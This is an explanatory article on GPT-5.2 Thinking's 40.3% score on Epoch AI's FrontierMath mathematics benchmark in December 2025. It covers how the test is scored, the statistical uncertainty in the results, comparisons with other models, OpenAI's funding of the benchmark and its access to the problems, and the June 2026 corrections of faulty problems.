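# GPT-5.2 Thinking's 40% on FrontierMath, December 2025

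## What FrontierMath tests and how a score is produced

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems that researchers use to measure how well AI models do mathematics. Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit that studies the course and effects of AI, launched it in November 2024 with funding from OpenAI. Nearly all the problems are unpublished, and each has an answer that a computer program can check. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 and reported that its Thinking version, which reasons at length before answering, had solved 40.3% of Tiers 1–3, the main part of FrontierMath. That score is for version 1 of the problem set, which Epoch AI replaced with a corrected version in June 2026.

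Epoch AI wanted a new test because the old ones had become too easy. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which announced the benchmark, reported that top models scored above 90% on two standard tests, GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of high school competition problems. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* gave a figure of 98% for the mathematics questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When every good model gets nearly everything right, a test can't show which model is better or whether next year's has improved. On the new problems, none of six leading models scored above 2%.

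### How mathematicians wrote the problems

More than sixty mathematicians worked on the first set, including professors, Fields medallists and question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main world contest for high school students. Each problem had to be new and unpublished. Its answer had to be an exact integer or an object such as a matrix or an algebraic expression, so that a script could compare it with the known solution. Many of the answers are very large numbers because each problem also had to be "guessproof", which Besiroglu and colleagues defined as a less than 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematical work.

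Other experts then reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch AI sent a random subsample through a second review and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, which it considered normal for a machine learning benchmark. That estimate was much too low, as the June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

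Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* says the problems are supposed to test background knowledge, creative problem solving and the ability to carry out long computations. They probably don't test all three equally. The people who wrote the Tiers 1–3 problems rated their own problems from 1 to 5 on how much knowledge, precision and creativity each one demanded. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* compared those ratings with the results of Deep Think, a Google model. Deep Think did worse on problems that needed more knowledge (a correlation of −0.22) and more precision (−0.24). The correlation for creativity was only −0.09, which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

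Epoch AI's explanation is that knowledge can substitute for creativity, since a solver who has read the right paper has less to invent. One contributor believed that the formula behind his problem appeared nowhere in the literature, but an AI model found it in slides he had written and forgotten. The correlations are all small and come from one model, so they are only weak evidence that a FrontierMath score measures knowledge and accurate calculation more than originality.

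### The four tiers

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The boundary between Tiers 3 and 4 is a little blurry, because Scientific American described the first three tiers as undergraduate, graduate and research level.

Version 1 had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI published 10 of the Tier 1–3 problems and 2 of the Tier 4 problems as samples, and it computes scores on the remaining 290 and 48 private problems unless it states otherwise. So 40.3% on Tiers 1–3 means 117 problems out of 290, and OpenAI's figure of 14.6% on Tier 4 means 7 out of 48.

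A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes the problems in that tier as taking weeks. Epoch AI finished the tier at a two-day meeting in 2025 and asked each participant to bring a problem built on a technique from their own research. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, looked at some of the harder problems in the original set. He thought the only near-term way to solve them without an expert in the area was to pair a semi-expert, such as a graduate student, with a modern AI and a lot of algebra software.

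Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* offers a rough human comparison. About forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts met at MIT, formed eight teams, and had 4.5 hours and internet access to solve 23 of the questions. The average team did worse than o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, but the humans did better if every problem solved by at least one team is counted. Epoch AI considers several hours per question typical, far more than the teams had, so the contest measured quick teamwork more than what a specialist could do with more time.

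### One public problem

The private problems can't serve as examples, but Epoch AI has discussed a variant of one of the public problems. The variant arose from a mathematical error in the original submission that changed the question, and it is somewhat easier than the actual problem.

The problem describes a way of rearranging a list of numbers, which a solver first has to recognise as the stack-sorting map. This procedure goes through the list from left to right and puts each number on a pile. Before adding a number, it takes any smaller numbers off the top of the pile and moves them to a new list. At the end, it moves whatever remains to the new list, starting from the top. The list 2, 3, 1 becomes 2, 1, 3. The quantity to be found involves *descents*, places where a larger number comes right before a smaller one. The list 2, 1, 3 has one.

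From there a solver needs a formula that Colin Defant published in 2020, or has to derive it again. The rest is routine computation.

The answer to this variant is very probably 281718171540, which Epoch AI's change log gives as the answer to a misworded public problem labeled PLD1. The log doesn't mention stack-sorting, but these digits are the first twelve decimals of 3 − e, where e = 2.71828… is the base of natural logarithms. One pass of stack-sorting leaves an average of 3 − e descents per entry in a very long random list.

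A solver is very unlikely to guess a twelve-digit answer, but can find it without understanding why it is right. Suppose a solver takes every ordering of one, two, three and four numbers, puts each through one sorting pass, and counts the descents. The averages are 0, 0, 1/6 and 5/12. Adding one to each average and dividing by one more than the length of the list gives 1/2, 1/3, 7/24 and 17/60. These results fall by 1/6, 1/24 and 1/120, which are 1/3!, 1/4! and 1/5! (3! means 3 × 2 × 1, and so on). If the pattern continues, the sequence converges to exactly 3 − e. The solver can compute the averages with a short Python script and reach this answer without proving that the pattern continues.

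Deep Think did something similar. Sometimes it recalled the published formula, though in one example it credited the wrong paper. When it tried to derive the formula instead, it succeeded only by computing small cases and extrapolating. Epoch AI designed the private problems to resist that strategy. How well they resist it probably depends on who wrote them. One contributor, who commented on the essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, had treated resistance to guessing as a critical constraint but thought that the problems varied greatly in how well they met it.

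### A run, step by step

To take a test, a language model needs software, called a *scaffold*, that passes it the questions, runs its code and collects its answers. According to Epoch AI's documentation, its own scaffold for version 1 handles each problem as follows.

1. The model receives a prompt with the problem and the type of answer it must give, for example an integer. The prompt also contains some advice: make a high-level plan first, and verify the answer before submitting it.
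2. The model reasons in writing and can run Python programs along the way. Each program has at most 30 seconds and starts from a blank state, so the model has to define everything again each time. Several libraries for algebra and number theory are available.
3. All of this counts against a limit of 1,000,000 tokens, the fragments of words in which language models read and write. At 660,000 tokens the scaffold forces the model to submit an answer in its next message. If the model goes past the million anyway, the conversation ends.
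4. To submit, the model hands in the code of a Python function with the name `answer()`. The function takes no input, has 30 seconds to run, and returns the answer. An enormous integer is therefore no trouble, because the model can submit the calculation that produces it.
5. A script checks the result. A correct answer earns one point. A wrong answer, or none, earns zero, and Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) confirms that there is no partial credit.

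The score is the number of points divided by the number of problems.

A FrontierMath score depends on the model, the scaffold and settings such as the token limit. Epoch AI raised that limit tenfold on 13 November 2025, four weeks before GPT-5.2 came out, because models were increasingly reaching it. Developers can also run the test their own way, as OpenAI did for its earlier models o3 and o3-mini without Epoch AI's involvement. Epoch AI listed a stronger scaffold, more computation and a different selection of problems as possible reasons why OpenAI's results differed from its own.

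Nobody reads the reasoning, and the model doesn't have to prove its answer. This omission matters a lot to working mathematicians, who regard a result without a proof as only a conjecture. Deep Think's attempts at an olympiad problem show that a model can reach the right answer with a wrong argument. The problem asks how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a board full of hidden monsters, and the right answer is three. Epoch AI posed it ten times. Deep Think answered "three" four times, and its argument was wrong each time. It sent the snail down two neighbouring columns and then asserted that a third attempt must succeed, without saying what that attempt was. An answer-only test would have given it four points out of ten. FrontierMath's rules exclude answers that easy to guess, so the risk is smaller there, but the stack-sorting example shows that it remains.

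The mathematician Kevin Buzzard made the same point in a 2025 online discussion in the Lean community, whose members write proofs that a computer can check. Citing Daniel Litt, another mathematician, Buzzard noted that guessing an answer can be much easier than proving it correct. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by a former olympiad medallist who has helped select problems for contests with numerical answers, adds that creative problems are surprisingly hard to write in that format. Its author suspects that many FrontierMath problems turned out more routine than their writers intended. The essay dates from the time of o3-mini, and its evidence is indirect because its author couldn't see the private problems either.

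In exchange, Epoch AI can run the test on any new model without human graders or arguments over partial credit. Proofs, at least those in ordinary language, need experts to read them.

### Chance variation and repeated attempts

Suppose Epoch AI had drawn its 290 problems from a much larger pool of similar ones. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score. The *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error is

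√(p(1 − p)/n)

For 117 of 290, p is 0.403 and the standard error is √(0.403 × 0.597 / 290) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points. A common rule of thumb is to allow two standard errors on either side, which gives a range of about 35% to 46%. For 7 of 48 on Tier 4, the standard error is about 5 points and the range is roughly 4% to 25%. One extra problem moves a Tier 4 score by 2 points, so small differences between models on that tier mean very little.

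Scores also vary by chance between runs, since a model doesn't produce the same reasoning twice. Epoch AI ran xAI's model Grok 4 twice on the same private problems in Tiers 1–3 and got 14% and 12%, which it treated as statistically indistinguishable. Faulty problems are a separate source of error from both kinds of chance variation. A wrong answer key shifts the score, and the standard error doesn't account for that shift.

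A model can solve different problems in different runs, so more attempts let it solve more problems at least once. *Pass@N* is the share of problems it solves at least once in N attempts. GPT-5 Pro, for example, solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. It solved eight different problems in total, so Epoch AI reported a pass@2 of 8 out of 48, or 17%. An ordinary score such as 40.3% allows one attempt per problem. Pass@N is informative on FrontierMath only because blind guessing almost never succeeds there, whereas any model could reach 100% on a multiple-choice test with enough attempts.

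The gap between the two measures can be large. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 29% of the private Tiers 1–3 problems on one attempt and 46% within 32 attempts. The gains shrank quickly, with a second attempt adding 5.4 points and the increase from 16 attempts to 32 adding 1.5. Epoch AI then picked ten problems at random from those that none of its runs had solved and gave GPT-5 another hundred attempts at each, but it solved none of them.

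## The December 2025 scores and the climb before them

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported at launch that GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 40.3% of Tiers 1–3 and 14.6% of Tier 4. GPT-5.1 Thinking, released a month earlier, solved 31.0% and 12.5%. Both models could run Python and used their maximum *reasoning effort*, the setting for how long a model thinks before it answers. That maximum was "high" for GPT-5.1 and a new level, "xhigh", for GPT-5.2. OpenAI gave no FrontierMath score for GPT-5.2 Pro, a separate version that costs twelve times as much per token.

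If the tests used the private problems, the percentages correspond to 117 and 90 solved problems in Tiers 1–3, and 7 and 6 in Tier 4. The Tier 4 test must have used the 48 private problems, because no whole number of problems out of 50 gives 14.6% or 12.5%. The Tiers 1–3 test presumably used private problems too, but its percentages don't confirm this, since 121 and 93 of the full 300 problems would round to the same figures.

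On that reading, GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 27 more problems than its predecessor in Tiers 1–3 and one more in Tier 4. Chance is unlikely to explain the gain in Tiers 1–3. It was 9.3 points, and the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points even if the two scores were independent. One extra problem in Tier 4 is not evidence of improvement.

Some of the gain could have come from longer thinking rather than a better model, since GPT-5.1 had no xhigh setting. Peter Smith, writing for an AI news site, reported that GPT-5.2 also scored above 40% on Tiers 1–3 at the "high" setting. If that is right, xhigh added little, but Smith didn't explain where the results came from.

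### Who ran the tests

OpenAI published the scores, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 with cutting-edge math capabilities* (2025) says OpenAI also ran the Tiers 1–3 test. Epoch AI must have had some part in the Tier 4 run. In October, it had explained that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and that Epoch AI was keeping the other 20 to itself. The run must have included some of those 20, because no whole number of problems out of 28 gives the Tier 4 score of 14.6%.

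OpenAI had every problem in Tiers 1–3 but not every solution, so it could run the test without help but couldn't grade all of it. OpenAI and Epoch AI had divided the work that way before, when OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can search the web, 16 times on these tiers and Epoch AI graded the answers.

OpenAI's launch notes mention only a "research environment" whose output might differ slightly from ChatGPT's. Epoch AI made no obvious public statement about the launch scores in December 2025. It was more explicit about a later model, disclosing in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* that it had tested GPT-5.4 before release. In *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews major AI releases, gathered all the outside test results he could find, and none were for FrontierMath.

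Epoch AI ran its own tests of GPT-5.2 at some point. Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch AI's results, lists Tiers 1–3 runs at low, medium, high and xhigh effort. Exact scores are harder to find. Smith's "above 40%" for two settings probably comes from those runs, because OpenAI had published only the xhigh figure.

The Tier 4 evidence is better. In January 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reproduced an Epoch AI chart with GPT-5.2 (xhigh) at 17%, or 8 of 48. Epoch AI had just credited the model with one more problem after finding a fault in its own grader, so the earlier score was 7 of 48, the same as OpenAI's launch figure. The simplest explanation is that both figures come from the same run, though a coincidence is quite possible with numbers this small.

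### How large was the lead over Gemini 3 Pro?

OpenAI claimed a new state of the art on Tiers 1–3. It compared GPT-5.2 only with its previous model, a habit that Mowshowitz called a "no one else exists" policy. The table in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* had a column for Gemini 3 Pro, Google's best model at the time, but the FrontierMath cells in that column were blank.

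Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro soon after the model's release in November and got 38% on Tiers 1–3 and 19% on Tier 4, with standard errors of 3 and 6 points. GPT-5.2 Thinking was therefore ahead by six to eight of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3.

Two runs of the same model can differ by about that much. In Epoch AI's runs of GPT-5, a single run solved 85 problems on average and two runs together solved 101, so each run solved about 16 problems that the other missed. Each of those 32 problems was equally likely to be solved by either run, so the typical difference between two runs' scores is √32, or between five and six problems. Because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are different models, the sets of problems they solve probably overlap less than those of two GPT-5 runs, which would make the chance variation larger.

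Epoch AI marked ten of Gemini 3 Pro's Tiers 1–3 problems wrong because errors in Google's programming interface (API) persisted through at least ten retries on each. At its usual success rate, the model would have solved about four of them, roughly halving OpenAI's lead.

On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Thinking solved seven problems to Gemini 3 Pro's nine, even though Epoch AI had marked three of Gemini's problems wrong for the same reason. A difference of two problems out of 48 is also well within chance variation. OpenAI's claim covered only Tiers 1–3, where its model did have the highest published score, but the scores don't show that the model was better at mathematics than Gemini 3 Pro. The two can't be compared on the corrected problems either, because Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* gives that model 67% and 32% on version 2 but has no scores for Gemini 3 Pro.

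### GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems, or 31%, against the previous high of 19%. Epoch AI first tried to test the model with the usual scaffold, but the requests kept timing out, so its staff ran the test by hand on the ChatGPT website.

A run by hand differs slightly from a run in Epoch AI's scaffold. When Epoch AI tested three other models by hand in October 2025, they could search the web through the websites, which they couldn't do in the scaffold. Epoch AI allows web search on FrontierMath because the problems aren't public. Web search probably didn't change the total much, at least for GPT-5 Pro, which solved six problems in a run on the website and six in a run in the scaffold.

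Models had solved 13 Tier 4 problems before this run. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those and four new ones, so it missed at most two of the nine that Gemini 3 Pro had solved. If it missed none, the two models' results differed on six problems, all solved by GPT-5.2 Pro. Two equally good models would produce a result that lopsided, in either direction, about 3% of the time. That figure rises to 7% if GPT-5.2 Pro missed one and 11% if it missed two. The lead is probably real, but 48 problems are too few to be sure.

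### From under 2% to 40%

The table gives the main scores on version 1 and the organisation that measured or published each one.

| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Six leading models | under 2% | – | Epoch AI |
| December 2024 | o3, before release | 25.2% | – | OpenAI |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini (high) | 32% | – | OpenAI |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini (high) | 11% | – | Epoch AI |
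| April 2025 | o3, as released | about 10% | – | Epoch AI |
| By October 2025 | GPT-5 | 25% to 29%, depending on settings | – | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 29% | 10% | Epoch AI, by hand |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% | Epoch AI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | Epoch AI |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 31.0% | 12.5% | published by OpenAI |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 40.3% | 14.6% | published by OpenAI |
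| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% | Epoch AI, by hand |

From top to bottom, the scores in the Tiers 1–3 column jump to 25% within weeks, reach 32%, fall to about 10% and then climb again. OpenAI itself measured all the scores in the early spike.

The gap between o3's scores drew the most attention. OpenAI announced the model in December 2024 with a score of 25.2%, but the version it released in April 2025 scored about 10% in independent tests, according to a TechCrunch report in the posts collected by Lightnews. Those posts also include a suggestion that the higher score came from an internal version that used more computation.

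Epoch AI believes OpenAI may also have used a different set of problems, the 180 from November 2024, whereas Epoch used the later set of 290. But that difference can't explain the whole drop, because a model that solved a quarter of the 180 and failed every problem added later would still have scored roughly 15% on the 290.

The 25.2% score doesn't match a whole number of problems out of 180, since 45 would be 25.0% and 46 would be 25.6%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs, or it may have used one of the earlier sets listed by systems-analysis.ru, which had 119 and 147 problems. Solving 30 of 119 or 37 of 147 would give 25.2%.

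More computation and a better scaffold probably account for most of the difference. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, had the written reasoning from the o3-mini run that scored 32%. He described it as extremely long, full of counterarguments, corrections and backtracking before the model settled on a solution. He was fairly sure the public could not get that performance from the model. OpenAI's early scores were therefore probably real results from a system that nobody outside the company could use.

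There doesn't seem to be the same gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for GPT-5.2. Their Tier 4 figures agree, and if Smith's report is accurate, their Tiers 1–3 figures are close too.

Epoch AI's own measurements give the fairest comparison. The released o3 scored about 10% in April 2025, GPT-5 scored 25% to 27%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% in November. Even these scores aren't fully comparable, because Epoch AI raised its token limit tenfold between testing GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

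At medium effort, GPT-5 scored 25% under the old limit of 100,000 tokens and 29% under the new, larger one. It had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of the problems, so solving those could have added at most 3 points, and the rest of the difference is probably chance. The larger limit may have mattered more for models that think longer, but it still explains only a small part of a rise of nearly 30 points in seven months.

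### Better reliability or new ability

A model can raise its score by solving problems no model had solved before, or by more consistently solving those that models already solve some of the time. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI worked out a way to distinguish the two in October 2025, two months before GPT-5.2.

Burnham started with GPT-5's 32 runs, which together solved 46% of the problems. Each doubling of the number of runs added about one point less than the doubling before it, which suggested that the model would never get past 50%. Some earlier work had suggested instead that pass@N grows in proportion to the logarithm of N, in which case every doubling would add the same amount and a model with enough attempts would eventually solve everything.

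Then Burnham pooled these runs with every other run that Epoch AI had, 127 in all, including 16 by ChatGPT Agent and 52 by models from various companies. Together they solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. The models mostly solved the same problems. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other model had.

ChatGPT Agent was the exception, solving 14 problems that no other model had. Burnham's explanation was that only ChatGPT Agent could search the web, which helps with problems that depend on obscure results. Deep Think also had web search in Google's app, but it solved two problems that nothing else had, in a single run, so web search remains a fairly good explanation.

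Burnham reached an estimated ceiling of 70% after adding the points that further attempts might bring: about 1 from GPT-5, 6 from ChatGPT Agent and, as a guess, another 6 from all the other models. The estimate is generous because he assumed that none of these gains would overlap. He also allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, which left about 20% that were sound but out of reach. The corrections of June 2026 showed that errors were far more common, so the 70% is better read as a ceiling on version 1, with its errors, than as a limit on what the models could do.

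If a new model's gains come from within the pool of 165 problems, it has become more reliable, but Burnham would count many gains from outside the pool as a meaningful advance in capability.

The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. Burnham considers a problem that takes ten steps, where a model gets each step right half the time. The model solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so it would usually fail even with 132 attempts, the most that GPT-5 had at any problem. If the model instead gets each step right 90% of the time, it solves the problem in about one attempt out of three. It has only become more reliable at each step, but from outside this looks like a new ability.

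GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 117 problems, well below the pool of 165 and fewer than the 134 that GPT-5 solved at least once in its 32 runs. If GPT-5 had solved all 134 in a single run, it would have scored 46%, well above GPT-5.2 Thinking's 40.3%. OpenAI argued in *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) that gains on FrontierMath reflect "stronger general reasoning and abstraction" rather than a narrow skill. That may be true, but GPT-5.2 could have earned the same score by making fewer mistakes on familiar kinds of problem, which would still be a valuable improvement for users.

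Epoch AI reported which Tier 4 problems were solved for the first time, and those results show both kinds of progress. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems, including four that no model had solved before. The next gain came mostly from reliability. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in March 2026, about 18 problems, and Epoch AI counted only one of them as new. The same model set a record of 50% on Tiers 1–3, about 145 problems, which is fewer than the 165 that earlier models had solved between them by October 2025.

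## Two doubts about the score: OpenAI's access and faulty problems

OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath problems and had most of the solutions, which might have inflated its model's 40.3% score. But 42% of the problems turned out to contain errors, which almost certainly lowered the score.

### How OpenAI's role came out

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes how the benchmark was funded and who owns the problems. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and settled on OpenAI, which contributed money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems that became Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else.

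Epoch AI also needed permission to name its funder. It asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024 but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement on 20 December. For six weeks, the public knew FrontierMath as a test independent of any AI company. On the day OpenAI presented o3 and its 25.2% score, Epoch AI added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support", without mentioning that OpenAI owned the problems and could read the solutions.

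Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know either. In January 2025, one of Epoch AI's contractors complained about this on the forum LessWrong. The contributors had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of them believed only Epoch AI would use their work. Their objection was partly about consent, since someone who writes hard problems to help the public track AI progress may not want to give one company a tool for speeding it up.

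Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said that Epoch AI should have pushed harder for openness, especially with the mathematicians. The contract had barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI, but Epoch AI later acknowledged that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was funding the work. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose sponsorship publicly without being asked. It also said it was finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

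In *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, Meyer (2025) quoted Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of the industry's claims, asking whether OpenAI had trained on the problems "directly or indirectly". Meyer's magazine, Fortune, asked OpenAI the same question but had received no answer when the article appeared.

### What OpenAI could see

Epoch AI has since published exact figures for the private problems.

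| | Private problems | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 |

These figures date from March 2026, but the Tier 4 numbers were the same in October 2025, so the table was very probably accurate when GPT-5.2 came out. The situation was better than at the time of o3, when the held-out set wasn't ready. Glazer believed OpenAI's o3 score but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on that set.

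OpenAI also agreed not to train its models on the material. The agreement was verbal, and nobody outside OpenAI can easily check whether the company has kept it. The agreement would still let OpenAI score several versions of a model on FrontierMath and keep the one that does best, since that involves no training on the problems. That version's lead would come partly from real ability and partly from luck on these particular problems. Google and other rivals can't do this because they don't have the problems.

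GPT-5.2 Thinking had not memorised all 237 solutions, since a model that had would have scored at least 82% on Tiers 1–3, about twice its actual score. It is harder to rule out a smaller benefit from OpenAI's access.

### Scores on the held-out problems

If OpenAI's access helped its models, they should do better on the problems it has than on equally hard problems it doesn't have. That would be a form of *over-fitting*, in which a model becomes better at a particular test than at the skill the test is meant to measure. Epoch AI has published several results that allow this comparison. The counts for GPT-5.4 Pro are calculated from the percentages Epoch gave.

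| Model | Problems | Solved, OpenAI has the solution | Solved, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) |

Epoch AI took GPT-5.2 Pro's result as "no evidence of over-fitting". It published only the counts for that model, so the following calculation is not its own. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance would produce a split this uneven if access made no difference and the two groups were equally hard. Suppose the 15 solved problems were a random draw from the 48. The probability that exactly k of them come from the 20 held-out problems is

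C(20, k) × C(28, 15 − k) / C(48, 15)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For k = 10 this is 184,756 × 98,280 / 1,093,260,079,344, or about 0.017. Adding the probabilities for 11 to 15 gives 0.020. Adding the outcomes at the other extreme that are at least as unlikely, which are those with two or fewer held-out problems, gives a p-value of 0.027. Chance alone would therefore produce such a lopsided result about 3% of the time, and the result leans the opposite way from over-fitting.

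The same test gives about 0.07 for GPT-5.4 Pro on Tier 4, which agrees with Epoch AI's statement that the difference isn't significant.

The held-out Tier 4 problems are probably just easier, since OpenAI's models can hardly benefit from not having the answers. That makes their higher score on those problems less reassuring. If the held-out problems are much easier, a model could have scored lower on the other 28 even if access had helped it there. Splitting the results of another company's model in the same way would test this. If Gemini 3 Pro, say, had a clearly wider gap in favour of the held-out problems, that would suggest that access had helped OpenAI's models. Epoch AI doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

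The evidence from Tiers 1–3, the tiers behind the 40.3%, is less favorable to OpenAI. GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points lower on the held-out problems than on the others. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five, so the gap proves nothing by itself. A difference in difficulty could also explain it. Besiroglu and colleagues say that Epoch AI withheld the solutions at random, but apparently only from the last batch of problems, which may have been harder than the rest. Withholding solutions also gives weaker protection on these tiers, because OpenAI has the statements of the held-out problems and could in principle have worked out the answers.

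If we assume, pessimistically, that the whole gap came from OpenAI's access and that GPT-5.2 Thinking benefited in the same proportion as GPT-5.4 Pro, then GPT-5.2 Thinking would have scored about 33% without that access instead of 40.3%. That is still above GPT-5's 29% but below Gemini 3 Pro's 38%, so even a moderate benefit could have decided which company held the record.

No split seems to be public for GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.2 Pro is the closest substitute, but it is a different model and its split covers only Tier 4.

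### How many problems were faulty

Epoch AI's early estimates of the error rate were all far too low. They ranged from 5%, in its announcement, to the 10% that Burnham allowed for. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems.

Two Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI repaired in January 2026 show how an error can lower a model's score. One was the problem with the faulty grader, which had rejected correct answers from GPT-5.2 at xhigh effort and from four other models or settings. Epoch AI could grade those answers again. The other problem was misstated, so Epoch AI had to correct it and test the new version on every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved it.

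Epoch AI then carried out a full audit. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that OpenAI prompted the audit after noticing more errors than expected while testing its models. If so, the access that made people distrust the scores also helped to improve the test. Epoch AI used two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to find suspicious problems, which mathematicians then reviewed. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that it believed most of the flags were valid.

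The final number was higher. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, dated 12 June 2026, gives these figures for the new version:

| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Together, the corrections and removals affected 147 of 350 problems, or 42%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called the errors "small but critical". Because the test checks only the final answer, a slip that readers would forgive in a research paper can invalidate a problem.

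The original reviewers probably missed so many errors because checking a problem properly can take nearly as long as solving it. By 2026 the models could solve most of the problems, so a disagreement between a strong model and the answer key had become a good sign that the key was wrong. This method misses an error when the model makes the same mistake as the problem's author, and the model's answer is still marked correct. Version 2 may therefore still contain some errors, and those would tend to favour the models.

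### What the 40.3% becomes

On version 2, Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 a score of 67% on Tiers 1–3, or about 191 of the 285 private problems, and 32% on Tier 4, or about 13 of the 41 private problems.

The faulty problems explain most of the rise on Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, so 172, or 57%, were sound from the start. If a model could earn points only on sound problems, the highest possible score on version 1 was about 57%. GPT-5.2 Thinking's 40.3% is 70% of that maximum, close to the 67% it scores on the corrected set.

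The match is only approximate. A model could earn a point on a faulty problem by reading a badly worded question as its author intended or by repeating the author's mistake. If 10 of the model's 117 points came from such problems, it solved about 64% of the sound ones, not 70%. The corrected problems may also be harder or easier than the others, and the two scores come from different runs.

On Tier 4, the audit found 19 of the 50 problems faulty, so 62% were sound. Dividing the launch score of 14.6% by 0.62 gives 24%, somewhat below the measured 32%. With only 41 problems, the standard error is 7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

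The corrections also provide some evidence about whether OpenAI's access raised the score. GPT-5.2 came out six months before version 2, so OpenAI couldn't have trained it on the corrected answers. At most 172 of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 were sound from the start, so the model must have solved at least 19 corrected ones to reach its total of 191. The real number is probably much higher. If it solved about 117 of the sound problems, as it did at launch, it also solved about 74 of the roughly 120 corrected ones, or a little over 60%. That isn't far below its 70% on the sound problems, even though OpenAI had the right answers to most of those. The comparison is rough, partly because some corrections may have changed only the wording. But it involves the same model that scored 40.3%, and it gives little sign that memorised answers produced that score.

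Epoch AI found that models ranked similarly on the corrected version 2, though every model scored higher. Comparisons between models therefore still hold fairly well. The errors mainly lowered scores overall, which made models look weaker at this kind of mathematics than they were.

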